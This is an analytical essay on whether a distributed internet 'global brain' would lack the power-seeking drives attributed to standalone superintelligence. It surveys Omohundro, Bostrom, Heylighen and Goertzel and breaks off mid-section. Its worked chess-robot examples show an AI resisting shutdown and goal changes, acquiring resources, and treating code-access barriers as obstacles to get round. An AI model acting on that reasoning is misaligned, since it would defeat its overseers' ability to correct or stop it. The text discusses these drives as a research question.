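# Whether a distributed global brain would lack the drives that make AI seek power

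## The global brain and the drives attributed to superintelligence

The global brain is the intelligence that some researchers expect to emerge from all the people and machines that the internet connects. Its thinking would take place in the communication among people, organisations and AI systems, much as a person's thinking takes place in the signals between neurons. A better-known picture of superhuman intelligence is the standalone superintelligence, a single AI system that far exceeds human ability and acts on its own goals. Several writers on AI risk expect such a system to protect itself and gather resources almost whatever its goals are. Their arguments assume an agent with a goal. Nobody has given the global brain a goal, so perhaps it could be enormously intelligent and still have no tendency to seek power.

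### The idea of a global brain

In *World Brain* (1938), the British novelist H. G. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia, open to everyone, with a large staff continually indexing human knowledge. He hoped it would give humanity "the conception of a common purpose". The phrase "global brain" comes from a 1982 book by Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions. Russell compared world society to an organism and thought that techniques such as meditation might help people reach a deeper unity.

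The Brussels cyberneticist Francis Heylighen includes both men in the history he gives in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*. He argues that the encyclopaedists relied too heavily on planning, and that Russell and his followers never explained how or why a new level of mind would appear. One of those followers, the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress, compared the brain's ten billion neurons to the nearly ten billion people who would soon live on earth. Heylighen calls this a coarse analogy, and the estimated number of neurons is now nearer a hundred billion.

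In 1996 Heylighen and his doctoral student Johan Bollen proposed a mechanism for the World Wide Web based on a rule from neuroscience, that the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they fire in close succession. Heylighen describes the web version in *The Global Brain FAQ* on Principia Cybernetica Web. If a user opens two pages within a short interval, the link between them gains weight, or a new link appears if there was none. Each page shows only the links above a minimum weight. The web would reorganise itself around its users' habits, without an editor.

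Heylighen and the American mathematician Ben Goertzel founded a discussion circle, the Global Brain Group, in the same year. The Global Brain Institute followed in 2012, with Heylighen as director (Peters, 2019, *Wiring the global brain*). It was based at CLEA, a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and funded by a donation from the Yuri Milner Foundation. It aimed to develop a theory of the global brain, build a mathematical and simulation model of it, and survey the technical and social changes that affect it.

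Global brain researchers also describe world society as a superorganism, a living system whose parts are themselves organisms, with the internet as its nervous system. Heylighen, however, wrote in his history of the idea that humanity does not yet qualify as a superorganism, because people still waver between cooperating and living off the efforts of others.

Heylighen's claim about control matters most for the question of drives. "No individual, organization or machine is in control of this system," he writes; its knowledge is spread over all its parts, and its intelligence comes from their interactions. But in the FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web, he says that participants control the network together, as consumers steer a market through demand, and that a body representing all users might sometimes have to change the rules. Peters likes the idea but thinks it leaves out ownership. Undersea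 cables carry 99 per cent of the internet's data, and the number that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon partly own had grown eightfold in five years. He argues that whoever owns the cables will govern the internet.

Heylighen says in the FAQ that the global brain is not an autonomous entity and that its overall goals will be humanity's. His model is again the market, whose goal is to satisfy demand, which is simply what the public wants. The network would also serve minority tastes, finding early jazz for one user and baroque music for another. When he writes elsewhere in the FAQ of "the GB's goals", he means goals that the network takes from its members, so it has none that it could pursue against them.

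### Utility functions

The arguments about standalone superintelligence depend on a more exact notion of a goal, the utility function, which gives every outcome a number. For each action, the agent multiplies each possible outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results. It can then choose the action with the highest total, called the expected utility.

Suppose a robot's utility is the number of chess games it wins. It can enter a weak tournament and certainly win 10 games, or enter a stronger league with an even chance of winning 30 games or none. The league's expected utility is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = 15, which is more than 10, so the robot enters the league. Anything the utility function leaves out has no effect on the robot's utility, so breaking furniture on the way to the board doesn't lower it.

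The chess robot comes from Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, who used it in a March 2008 lecture published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). Few engineers write an explicit utility function into a machine, so he needed a reason to think that advanced systems would end up with one anyway. He used the expected utility theorem from economics, according to which an agent must act as if it were maximising some utility function, given some set of probabilities, or it can lose resources and gain nothing by its own standards. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel from one to the next, and a competitor who notices can make money from it.

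Markets and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that some rival is already exploiting. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself has reason to remove all its weaknesses before a rival exploits them, as long as the repairs don't take too many resources. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, therefore expected self-improving systems to converge on a single architecture, the rational agent of economics, whether they started as neural networks, theorem provers or something else. He thought the same pressure applied to collective agents with many components, and said in the lecture that irrationality in a whole often comes from conflict between parts that are each locally rational.

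The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, is less sure about this step. He argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that the possibility of exploitation gives an agent no strong general reason to correct every inconsistency in its beliefs. An agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and it saves the effort of correcting them.

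### The instrumental drives

Omohundro's best-known statement of the argument is *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence that appeared in the proceedings in February 2008. He expects sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have several "drives", by which he means tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

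Bostrom stated the idea more generally four years later. He distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help achieve something else. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental goals would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He notes that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The word is still widely used, and "instrumental drives" here means only tendencies that help with almost any final goal.

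Bostrom pairs this with a second claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. If the thesis is right, nobody can assume that a superintelligence will have kind aims, and outsiders may be able to predict only its instrumental goals.

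Four of these tendencies matter for the global brain, and the chess robot can illustrate each with invented figures. Suppose that, if left alone, the robot will play 1,000 more games and win 500.

The simplest drive is self-preservation. Suppose the chess-playing robot's owner is about to unplug it. If it lets this happen, it wins no more games. If it resists, and resistance works six times in ten, it can expect 0.6 × 500 = 300 wins. So it resists, although its utility function contains no term for survival. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew can explain this to his friends, while very clever adults still dispute it. The same reasoning applies to goals other than chess. An agent that wants to count sand or calculate the digits of pi can also do more of it if it continues to exist.

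Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to preserve itself when its final goal extends some way into the future and its continued presence would make success more likely in many situations. Survival does not have to mean the survival of one machine. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) expects systems to copy themselves and scatter the copies, so that the loss of any one matters less. Each copy would still usually try to preserve itself, since it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

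An agent also has reason to protect its goals from change. Suppose the owner wants to reprogram the robot to value checkers as much as chess. The robot would then win 250 games of chess and 400 of checkers, for a score of 650 under its new utility function, compared with 500 now. But it has to decide using its current function, which counts only the 250 chess games, so it will try to prevent the change. The same holds for any final goal, because an agent that stops caring about something will probably do less to bring it about.

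There are exceptions. For instance, an agent might commit to retaliating and let its rivals see that commitment to deter them. The argument also applies only to final goals; a sensible agent revises its subgoals all the time.

Bostrom considers keeping the same goals more fundamental than self-preservation, for a reason that is relevant to networks. Software agents could copy themselves, swap memories and download one another's skills. A population of them might be less like a society of separate people than a "functional soup", in which individuals would be better distinguished by their final values than by their bodies or memories. For such agents, keeping the same goals would be a key part of survival.

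The robot has reason to improve itself when the gains outweigh the losses. If it gives up 50 games to rewrite its search algorithm and then wins 60 per cent of the remaining 950 instead of half, it ends with 570 wins rather than 500. It gives up those games only once but benefits for the rest of its working life, so the earlier it makes the change the better. Better reasoning and better technology help with nearly any task. In his 2008 lecture, Omohundro doubted that engineers could prevent self-improvement by denying a system access to its own code, because a capable system would treat the barrier as one more problem to solve. It might, for example, build a second program to do calculations it cannot do itself.

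Bostrom adds that an agent may not always seek more intelligence. Intelligence takes time, storage and processing power, and an agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little need for its own. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

The robot also has a reason to acquire resources. With more computers it might win 700 games out of 1,000, and with money it could buy the computers. Space, time, matter and free energy are useful for almost any goal, and an agent whose utility function does not mention other people has no built-in reason to care whom it harms in getting them. Even an agent with a modest goal can have a use for more resources. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are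 32. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop as long as it has nothing better to do.

Bostrom thinks the case for unlimited resource acquisition is clearest for a singleton, his term for an agent with no serious rivals. An agent that lacks the technology to gather resources easily, or that faces competitors of similar power, may find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort.

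### From the drives to the network

All four arguments proceed in the same way. They take an agent with a final goal, compare the futures open to it by how well they serve that goal, and find that the agent does better in the futures where it survives, keeps its goal, improves and has more to work with. Without the goal there is nothing to compare the futures by. Combined with Heylighen's account of the network, this suggests an inference:

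1. Instrumental drives arise only in an agent that has a goal of its own.
2. The global brain has no goal of its own.
3. Therefore the global brain lacks the instrumental drives.

The word "only" is an addition to what Omohundro and Bostrom argue. Both say that goals give rise to drives, and neither tries to show that only goals do, but the conclusion does not follow without the word. The second premise rests on Heylighen's answer that the network's goals will be those of humanity. His research group models the network's work as challenge propagation, in which members pass a problem or opportunity along, each dealing with part of it.

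Opponents can dispute the claim that drives need a goal, in particular a single fixed one. A system with many or changing aims might still do better with more power.

Others reject the claim that the network has no goal of its own. It might acquire one in two ways. Members with different aims might come to act as a group agent, a collective that has its own aims and beliefs and acts on them consistently. Or selection might favor networks that happen to defend themselves and grow. If those are the networks that last, the survivors will eventually behave as though survival were their goal, although nobody chose it.

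Someone could accept that a global brain would lack the drives that make AI seek power and still doubt that this makes anyone safer. Its members include companies, governments and AI systems, and Omohundro's argument applies to any of them that pursues a goal, whether or not it applies to the network.

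## How challenge propagation coordinates people and machines

If nobody directs the global brain, it needs another way to get each problem to the people and machines that can solve it. The Global Brain Institute proposes challenge propagation, in which members pass challenges to one another. Heylighen and four colleagues set out the idea in a 2012 working paper, *Foundations for a Mathematical Model of the Global Brain*, and he developed it two years later in *Challenge Propagation*.

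### What counts as a challenge

Heylighen defines a challenge as "a phenomenon that invites action from an agent". A reviewer on the Landing, a site at Athabasca University, quotes this in *challenge propagation towards a theory of distributed intelligence and the global brain* and points out that it covers opportunities as well as problems. Heylighen also ties the idea to natural selection, calling a challenge "a promise of fitness gain for action relative to inaction". In other words, the agent can expect to do better by acting than by doing nothing:

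value of a challenge = expected benefit of acting − expected benefit of doing nothing

Whether something is a challenge depends on somebody's preferences. Suppose a £200 repair to a leaking roof would save the owner £1,000 in damage. Repairing it would leave the owner £800 better off than doing nothing, so the leak is a challenge for the owner. It isn't a challenge for a passer-by who would have to pay for the repair and would get nothing back, because they have no reason to act.

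In *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand*, Heylighen represents an agent's knowledge of what to do as condition-action rules of the form a → b, meaning "if a, then do b". The rule "tiger → flee" leads straight to an action. The rules "tiger → predator", "predator → danger" and "danger → flee" lead to the same action in steps. Each rule has a strength between 0 and 1. If two rules compete, the agent follows the stronger one, and if several act together, each contributes in proportion to its strength. A rule that keeps succeeding becomes stronger.

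Real challenges usually have several parts, which a vector (an ordered list of numbers) can represent. *Hierarchical organization versus self-organization* (Busseniers, 2014) describes simulations at the institute that use vectors to represent what agents need. Each position stands for one product, with a 1 if the agent needs it and a 0 if it doesn't. An agent that needs the first and third of four products has the vector (1, 0, 1, 0). Larger numbers can also show how much of each part of a problem is still unsolved.

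### Passing on the unsolved part

The first member to meet a challenge can usually deal with only part of it, and the rest becomes a new challenge for members with different abilities. In Heylighen's example, you introduce a lonely friend to some people you know. They may not be quite the people he hoped to meet, but they can introduce him to others. Members stop passing the challenge on when no further improvement is worth the effort.

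Challenges travel along links, each with a direction and a weight. When members benefit from a challenge, the link that carried it gains weight, so later challenges are more likely to take the same route. The network therefore learns where to send challenges, although no member has a map of it.

This extends an older idea called spreading activation. In a neural network, an active unit passes activation to the units it connects to, in proportion to the weights of the connections. If aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j, then unit j receives

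aⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ

A page on Principia Cybernetica Web applies this to web search. Someone looking for documents about pets may miss a useful one that uses the word "animal" instead. If "pet" has an activation of 1 and its link to "animal" has a weight of 0.6, "animal" receives an activation of 0.6, and the search can find the document.

Challenge propagation differs from spreading activation, in which units only pass on a quantity, because each member works on the challenge before passing it on, so the next member receives a different problem. Its learning rule counts benefit, whereas Heylighen and Bollen's 1996 rule for the web counted use, whether or not the user gained anything. The newer rule is closer to the account of the brain in Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007), in which connections grow stronger if their use succeeds and otherwise weaken.

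### Following the challenge

Most models of problem-solving follow an agent through a space of problems. A chess program, for example, starts from one position and searches through the positions it could reach. Heylighen wanted to allow for an unlimited number of agents, which would be too many to follow, so he follows the problem instead, as "a challenge traveling (propagating) across a space of agents".

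In challenge propagation, each member can recognise a small improvement and know somebody to pass the rest to, without understanding the whole problem or being involved from start to finish. A chess program, by contrast, has to represent its goal throughout the game. Omohundro's arguments about drives start from an agent that compares whole futures, and challenge propagation can work without such an agent.

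The reviewer on the Landing calls the change of perspective brilliant but asks whose challenge it is. A challenge must have a subject, someone for whom acting is better than not acting. The subject is easy to identify when it is one person, but the reviewer finds it hard to see what fitness could mean for a collective apart from usefulness to its members.

The reviewer also doubts Heylighen's use of open source software as an example of self-organisation, because a very small group controls the development of Linux, the open source operating system, through rigid procedures. Volunteers solve separate challenges largely on their own, and that group decides how the pieces fit together. I think this objection is more serious than the reviewer does, because it means that successful coordination on the internet isn't by itself evidence that nobody is in charge.

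### A request passes through three members

In a hypothetical example, the refrigerator that holds a village clinic's vaccines has broken down. The clinic needs someone to find the fault, supply a part and fit it. The vector (4, 4, 2) gives the size of each task, so the unsolved total is 10.

The clinic first asks a diagnostic program, which narrows the fault down to the compressor and solves 3 of the 4 points of diagnosis, leaving (1, 4, 2). The parts dealer with the strongest link to the program (weight 0.45) has nothing in stock, so the program passes the request to a second dealer (weight 0.4). The second dealer identifies the exact model and sends a compressor that almost fits, leaving (0, 1, 2). The dealer passes the rest to an electrician, who makes an adapter and installs the compressor.

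Heylighen describes in words how strengths adapt to success. One simple formula that fits his description is

new weight = w + 0.5 × s × (1 − w)

where w is the old weight and s is the share of the original problem that the receiving member solved. The 0.5 sets the speed of learning, and the factor (1 − w) keeps the weight below 1. For the link from the program to the second dealer, the calculation is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.52.

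| Member | Receives | Solves | Passes on | Weight of the link to this member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic program | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0.50 → 0.575 |
| Second parts dealer | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Electrician | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.20 → 0.32 |

The program's link to the second dealer (0.52) is now stronger than its link to the first (0.45), so next time the program will try the second dealer first. No one has compared the two dealers or decided to change suppliers.

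### Offer networks

Ben Goertzel proposed a practical system along these lines, the offer network, which would match what people offer with what they need, without money. Ordinary barter works badly because two people can trade only if each wants what the other has. Goertzel would write each offer as a rule, A → B, meaning that someone will give B if they receive A, and have software look for loops. Suppose a plumber will fix a tap in return for bread, a baker will give bread in return for bookkeeping, and a bookkeeper will do bookkeeping in return for having a tap fixed. The software could arrange a trade among all three, even though no two of them could trade on their own.

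Heylighen connects this with challenge propagation by treating needs as queries of the form ? → b, meaning "what would bring about b?" The software can work backwards by passing on the query. For example, if you want a date, you ask your friend Carl, who asks Lisa, who asks Beth, until someone knows a suitable person. The software can also work forwards by passing on an offered solution, as when Beth introduces a single friend to Lisa, who introduces him to Carl, who introduces him to you.

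Heylighen's main objection to money is that people keep accumulating it, because it buys almost anything and, unlike food or rest, doesn't lose its value to them once they have enough. For many of them it has become an end in itself. This is very close to Bostrom's account of instrumental drives, which explains why agents with different goals would all want resources. Heylighen hopes that an offer network would remove the problem, but he also wants to give each user a reputation that rises when they give and makes others more willing to help them. Reputation would then be useful for almost any purpose too, so users would have a similar reason to accumulate it.

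Heylighen's *The offer network protocol* (2016) goes further towards implementation. A protocol would formally define agents, offers, needs and the rules connecting them. Algorithms would then look for self-sustaining subnetworks, whose members together produce everything they consume. The plumber, baker and bookkeeper form a very small one. His roadmap adds existing technologies step by step, including the Internet of Things, recommendation systems and reinforcement learning. It also includes governance through legal constraints and "nudging".

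He expects the finished platform to handle nearly all practical and theoretical problems. That is an extraordinary claim for a system that *Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand* describes as little more than a promising idea so far. Exact matches are hard to find without money to make up the difference between unequal goods, and every offer would need a precise, machine-readable description. He suggests a surplus of unconditional gifts could fill the gaps.

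### Simulations

Busseniers tested coordination in networks of 121 agents with three different structures. In the hierarchical network, small clusters made up larger ones, and each cluster had a leader linked to everyone in it. In the random network, the links between agents were random. In the third, which Busseniers calls non-hierarchical, each new agent was more likely to connect to agents that already had many links.

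The first simulation was about alignment. Each agent had a number between 0 and 1, shown as a shade of grey, and at every step it moved halfway towards the average of its neighbours:

nᵢ ← nᵢ + Σⱼ (nⱼ − nᵢ) / (2 × number of neighbours)

An agent at 0.2 with neighbours at 0.6 and 0.8 would move to 0.45. Busseniers gave agents a higher fitness the closer they were to their neighbours:

fitness = √(number of neighbours / Σⱼ (nᵢ − nⱼ)²)

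Mean fitness was highest in the hierarchical network, at 131.7, compared with 124.4 in the non-hierarchical network and 92.0 in the random one. But agents in the hierarchical network differed most from their network as a whole, by an average of 0.0353, compared with 0.0126 in the non-hierarchical network and 0.0078 in the random one. They agreed well with their neighbours, but their clusters diverged from one another.

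The second simulation is closer to challenge propagation because what one agent leaves over can be useful to another. Each agent needs certain products and turns the ones it gets into waste products, which its neighbours can use. Let nᵢ(k) be 1 if agent i needs product k, let fᵢ(k) be 1 if it obtains that product as food, and let gᵢ(k) be 1 if it has that product as waste. Then:

- fᵢ(k) = 1 if nᵢ(k) = 1 and at least one neighbour j has gⱼ(k) = 1; otherwise fᵢ(k) = 0.
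- gᵢ(p(k)) = fᵢ(k), where p(k) is the product that k turns into.
- The fitness of agent i is the sum of gⱼ(k) over all its neighbours j and all the products k that it needs.

At each step, an agent tried ten random swaps of two positions in its list of needs and kept the best one if it raised the agent's fitness. Busseniers compared this with a version in which every agent automatically had all the food it needed, so that one agent's improvement couldn't increase the supply to the next. The table gives the average rise in fitness over each simulation. The standard deviation, in brackets, measures how much agents differed.

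| Network | Without propagation | With propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 3.21 (3.15) | 10.50 (16.58) |
| Non-hierarchical | 3.17 (2.58) | 7.86 (6.73) |
| Random | 3.07 (2.24) | 7.01 (3.00) |

Propagation more than doubled the average gain in every network, which supports the claim that local improvements can spread without a plan. It also made the gains much less equal, especially in the hierarchical network, and agents with more links gained more. Part of that advantage comes from the scoring, which counts a product again for each neighbour that supplies it. Busseniers suggests counting each product only once in future. No agent had most of the influence in any network, though Busseniers admits that the definition of influence was still poor.

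The links in these simulations stayed fixed while the agents adapted by changing what they needed, so the simulations don't test the link-strengthening rule. In 2014 Heylighen's group was also developing a larger simulation, whose weighted links would strengthen when agents benefited from the challenges those links carried.

Later simulations tested offer networks. Veitas (2019) models decentralised exchange in *Synthetic Cognitive Development of decentralized self-organizing systems*, a doctoral thesis that Heylighen supervised. He was partly funded by the foundation behind SingularityNET, a project to build a decentralised market for AI services. SingularityNET's *Decentralized computing in OfferNet(s)* explains the model. Each agent knows some other agents and has one or more exchanges to propose, each consisting of an item it demands and an item it offers. Items have values between 0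 and 1, and the similarity of two items is 1 − |v₁ − v₂|. Items valued at 0.7 and 0.8 therefore have a similarity of 0.9, and an agent can decide whether that is close enough to accept one in place of the other.

SingularityNET's *Experiment #1* reports 1,554 simulations comparing two ways of finding a loop of exchanges. The researchers hid a chain of matching offers among randomly chosen agents and gave another agent the offer that would complete the loop. A centralised search examined the whole network, while a decentralised search started from each agent and spread through its acquaintances up to a fixed distance.

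The decentralised search always found the loop in "small-world" networks, where any two agents were at most about ten steps apart, as long as it could search that far. In random networks it often failed, and even a search distance of 30 steps didn't guarantee success. The decentralised search was slightly faster than centralised search when there were few links between similar items, but slower when there were more than about a million.

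The researchers conclude that centralised search won't be feasible for networks with millions of agents and items. They may be right, since the computation many such algorithms need rises steeply with network size, but their plot of how centralised search slows down covers only runs with 50 to 800 agents. The experiment also tested only whether agents could find a loop that already existed. SingularityNET left learning from the traces of earlier searches to a later experiment, so this one isn't evidence for the link rule.

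### Where the preferences are

Most of the preferences in the model belong to the members. These preferences determine what counts as a challenge, which improvements are worth making and when to stop, but they can change. In Busseniers's second simulation, the agents became fitter by learning to need whatever their neighbours threw away, so a network can satisfy more needs without giving its members what they originally wanted.

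What the network learns also depends on how benefit is measured. In the clinic example, benefit meant the share of the problem that a member solved. Suppose it had meant profit instead, and the second dealer had earned an s of 0.8 by selling the clinic an unnecessarily expensive compressor. The program's link to that dealer would have risen to 0.64 instead of 0.52, and the network would have learned to send more customers to a dealer who overcharges.

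The link-strengthening rule favours whatever is counted as a benefit. It adjusts links one at a time, after the event, without comparing possible futures for the network. Many of these adjustments together might still amount to a goal that nobody chose. In an offer network, whoever writes the protocol and its legal constraints would add their own preferences. SingularityNET sets no goals in advance for its model, but accepts that designers could influence which goals emerge by limiting what agents can do.

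Heylighen also describes society as an autonomous system that can survive and grow, with a largely implicit value system that treats education and clean water as good for its development and crime and disease as bad. This is hard to reconcile with his statement in the FAQ that the global brain is not an autonomous entity. None of the formulas above contains a term for these values, so for now they are part of his interpretation of the model rather than the model itself.

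Challenge propagation doesn't maximise any quantity for the network as a whole. Busseniers reports mean fitness, but the agents never use it. Each agent considers only its own fitness, and when it changes its needs, it may stop producing something a neighbour relies on.

Offer networks are different, at least in ambition. Heylighen wants his protocol to "maximize synergy" among all agents on the planet, and Goertzel originally wanted to find the set of exchanges that would best satisfy as many agents as possible. SingularityNET dropped that requirement and accepts results that are good enough. A matching program built to Goertzel's original specification would have an objective for the whole network. But Bostrom's argument for self-preservation requires a goal that extends into the future, such as maximising the number of needs met over the next ten years. A program that ranks only the exchanges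 available today has no such goal.

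## The case that a global brain would have no drives of its own

Challenge propagation can coordinate people and machines without a goal for the whole network. That alone doesn't rule out drives, since a process without a goal might still produce something that has one. Global brain researchers have further reasons for expecting no drives, but they have given them in pieces, across several works. Put together, the case runs like this:

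1. Superhuman intelligence will arise in a network of people and machines, not in a single AI system. Heylighen has argued this since at least 2012.
2. Such a network can be intelligent without anyone giving it a goal. David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas argued this when both worked at the Global Brain Institute.
3. A system has drives of its own only if it has to maintain itself and natural selection has made it good at doing so. Heylighen argues this about organisms and AI.
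4. Goals that come from someone else won't lead to dangerous drives either, because no physically possible system could maximise a realistic utility function. This too is Heylighen's argument about AI.
5. Therefore the global brain will have no drives of its own. Ben Goertzel comes closest to this conclusion, though he puts most of it as questions.

### Why the intelligence would be distributed

In his 2012 paper *A brain in a vat cannot break out*, Heylighen replied to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had defended the idea that AI might design better AI until it far surpassed people. He objected that intelligence depends on constant interaction with the world, which a program working on its own code doesn't have. He also argued that nobody could simply install the right values in a machine, whereas a global brain would draw on the choices of billions of people.

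Heylighen (2026) returns to the first of these arguments in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Language models learned quickly because people had already spent millennia observing the world and writing down what they found. He expects that once a model has absorbed all that, it will get diminishing returns from further work on itself. Crime statistics, for example, may show where crime is likely, but no system can work out from them which person will commit which crime at what moment, because nobody has the data. Getting new data takes people, sensors, robots and telescopes, and he thinks no AI system could manage it alone.

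He therefore expects people and AI to form a network in which each makes up for the other's limitations. In an abstract on the P2P Foundation's *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, he says this network's role is to tackle every challenge facing the global superorganism.

This is a good reason to think that a superhuman intelligence would need wide contact with the world, but a weaker reason to think that it would have no centre. A single AI system could also operate sensors and robots, and pay people to do what it couldn't, so it would depend on many others while still pursuing one goal.

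On the institute's page for a 2015 talk, Heylighen also predicts that the network will eventually be benevolent as well as extremely knowledgeable and powerful, though he sees many dangers on the way. A network without drives could be indifferent to people, so something would have to make it favour what is good for them. In Heylighen's account, the preferences of its members would do this.

### Intelligence without a goal

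The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". By that definition, a global brain with no goals would have no intelligence, so anyone who expects a superintelligent network without goals needs a different definition.

In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) object that Legg and Hutter start too late, with an agent that already has a goal and therefore a problem to solve. They think general intelligence begins earlier, when the problem is formed. They also doubt that a broader goal would help, because if a goal covered everything, any action that achieved one part of it would damage another.

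They describe open-ended intelligence as a process in which a varied population of agents becomes more and more coordinated. The process is "not directed or limited by an a priori given goal or challenge". They see it in beehives, slime moulds, human societies, the growth of brains and the evolution of life.

A market price is a simple example. Sellers in different parts of a large market start by asking different amounts for the same thing. As buyers and sellers exchange information, the differences shrink until there is nearly a single price. Nobody aimed at that price, but it then influences what everyone does. Weinbaum and Veitas think values in general come about this way, as products of coordination.

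They describe two mechanisms. In the first, agents that coordinate well interact more often, as people at a multilingual party drift towards those who speak their language. In the second, agents restrict one another's behaviour until each can respond sensibly to the rest. The first resembles the link-strengthening rule in challenge propagation.

They also sketch a way to measure coordination. It uses entropy, a measure in bits of how uncertain something is. An agent that is equally likely to be in either of two states has an entropy of 1 bit. For a group of agents,

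integration = sum of the members' separate entropies − entropy of the whole group

Suppose two trading programs, A and B, are each as likely to buy as to sell, and always make the same choice as each other. Each has an entropy of 1 bit. The pair also has an entropy of 1 bit, because anyone who knows what A did knows what B did. Their integration is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

If a third program, C, agrees with A and B 89 per cent of the time, the pair's behaviour provides about half a bit of information about C's. Dividing the pair's integration by this figure gives what Weinbaum and Veitas call the cluster index, here 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. A value well above 1 indicates that a group has become distinct from its surroundings, and A and B have begun to do so. The calculation requires no information about what any of the programs is trying to achieve.

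Integration can't be the whole of intelligence, since a crowd of identical agents would score very highly and do nothing interesting. Weinbaum and Veitas therefore combine it with "operational complexity", the variety of ways in which the group can behave. Their formula for it doesn't match their description. They write that completely independent agents have the highest operational complexity, but the formula adds up the information that different parts of the group share, which is zero for independent agents. They leave open how to combine the two measures and list measurement among the problems still to solve.

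Coordination can be described without mentioning goals, but this doesn't show that a highly coordinated network would be good at curing diseases or running an economy, abilities people usually expect of a superintelligence.

Weinbaum and Veitas address self-preservation more directly. They argue that sense-making begins before there is any individual to preserve, and has no necessary bias towards preserving one. Structures both form and break up in the process. This is their reply to the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science which holds that an organism makes sense of the world by judging how events affect its own survival. In their view, most things have "fluid identities", which means they gradually gain and lose parts and may end up radically different from how they began. A network with a fluid identity would have no obvious reason to protect its present goals from change,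 whereas Bostrom expects a standalone superintelligence to do so.

However, they also describe how self-preservation can start. A network is operationally closed when each of its processes depends on others in the network and supports others. Such a system keeps itself going, evaluates events by how they affect it, and tends to resist further change. Its own persistence becomes "a prime directive". They regard rigidly closed systems as special cases but don't rule out that a global brain could be one.

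They argue, then, for intelligence without a goal given in advance. Step 5 requires that the network never acquire a goal, which their theory does not guarantee. They call values "consolidated goals" and say that the products of open-ended intelligence are inherently unpredictable. Contrary to step 5, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) predicts in her Petrus Hispanus Lectures global brain networks that evolve goals and behave like agents.

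### Whether a global brain has a utility function

In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) uses the idea of open-ended intelligence to argue against the usual picture of AI risk. He points out that people's goals shift constantly and have only a limited influence on what they do. Economists have had trouble fitting utility functions even to economic behaviour, and he sees no hope of doing it for art or romance. His own AI project, OpenCog, gives its system explicit goals, but he says these only guide the system and it can redefine them as it goes along.

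He grants that some utility function might fit the behaviour of any finite system, but he compares this with the epicycles of ancient astronomy, the extra circles that let astronomers keep believing that the planets moved round the earth.

This concession changes what step 5 can mean. One possible utility function assigns 1 to the complete history of what the internet's users and machines did last year, and 0 to every other possible history. The network maximised this function perfectly, but the function is useless for prediction because nobody could have written it down before the year was over. A global brain will always have a utility function in this trivial sense. The important question is whether it has one simple enough to predict what it will do next, and Goertzel thinks that such functions will describe superintelligent systems badly.

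He is also unimpressed by Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because it only covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and he would rather know which goals real systems are likely to have. He says thermodynamics allows in principle that your head might reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken with a passion for Chairman Mao, but nobody worries about it. Weinbaum told him that competence and goals "co-evolve and co-determine each other", and that nobody can therefore seriously separate them.

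Goertzel mostly asks questions about the global brain itself. He asks "What would be the goals of such a global brain?", what its utility function would be, and whether these are even the right concepts. Elsewhere in the review he wonders whether a distributed "mind-network" might have motives that go well beyond guarding its boundaries and accumulating resources. He gives no firm answer, but he says that if people gradually merge with machines, there is no particular reason to expect a "pathological superintelligent system" to result, since people are not simple utility maximisers.

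That argument assumes that people will still have a significant role in the network. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis doubts it. He thinks matter could do vastly more computing than it does in brains, so a hybrid of people and machines must either hold its machines back to keep the balance or become essentially nonhuman, with people doing perhaps one quadrillionth of the thinking.

Goertzel replies that people haven't made ants obsolete, and that early global brains may influence how superintelligence begins. The comparison with ants is a poor defence of his conclusion, because his argument works only if a global brain inherits its motives from its human members, and ants have no influence on what people want.

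Even if people remain important, Goertzel's observation about them is limited evidence about the systems they form. An organisation can have fairly narrow aims while its members have all sorts of aims. Few employees of a mining company, for example, care above all about selling ore.

### Where drives come from

In his 2026 paper, Heylighen goes further than doubting that goals are a useful concept and explains where drives come from and why AI would lack them. The paper is mostly about organisms and language models, with a single paragraph on the global brain near the end.

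A thirsty animal will walk a long way to find water, while a river that dries up does nothing to replenish itself. Heylighen explains the difference by autopoiesis, the process by which a living system continually produces and maintains its own parts. An organism has to take in food and oxygen, turn them into proteins, membranes and organs, and get rid of the waste, or it dies. Natural selection eliminated the organisms that were bad at this, and the survivors have an inherent urge to maintain themselves, grow and reproduce.

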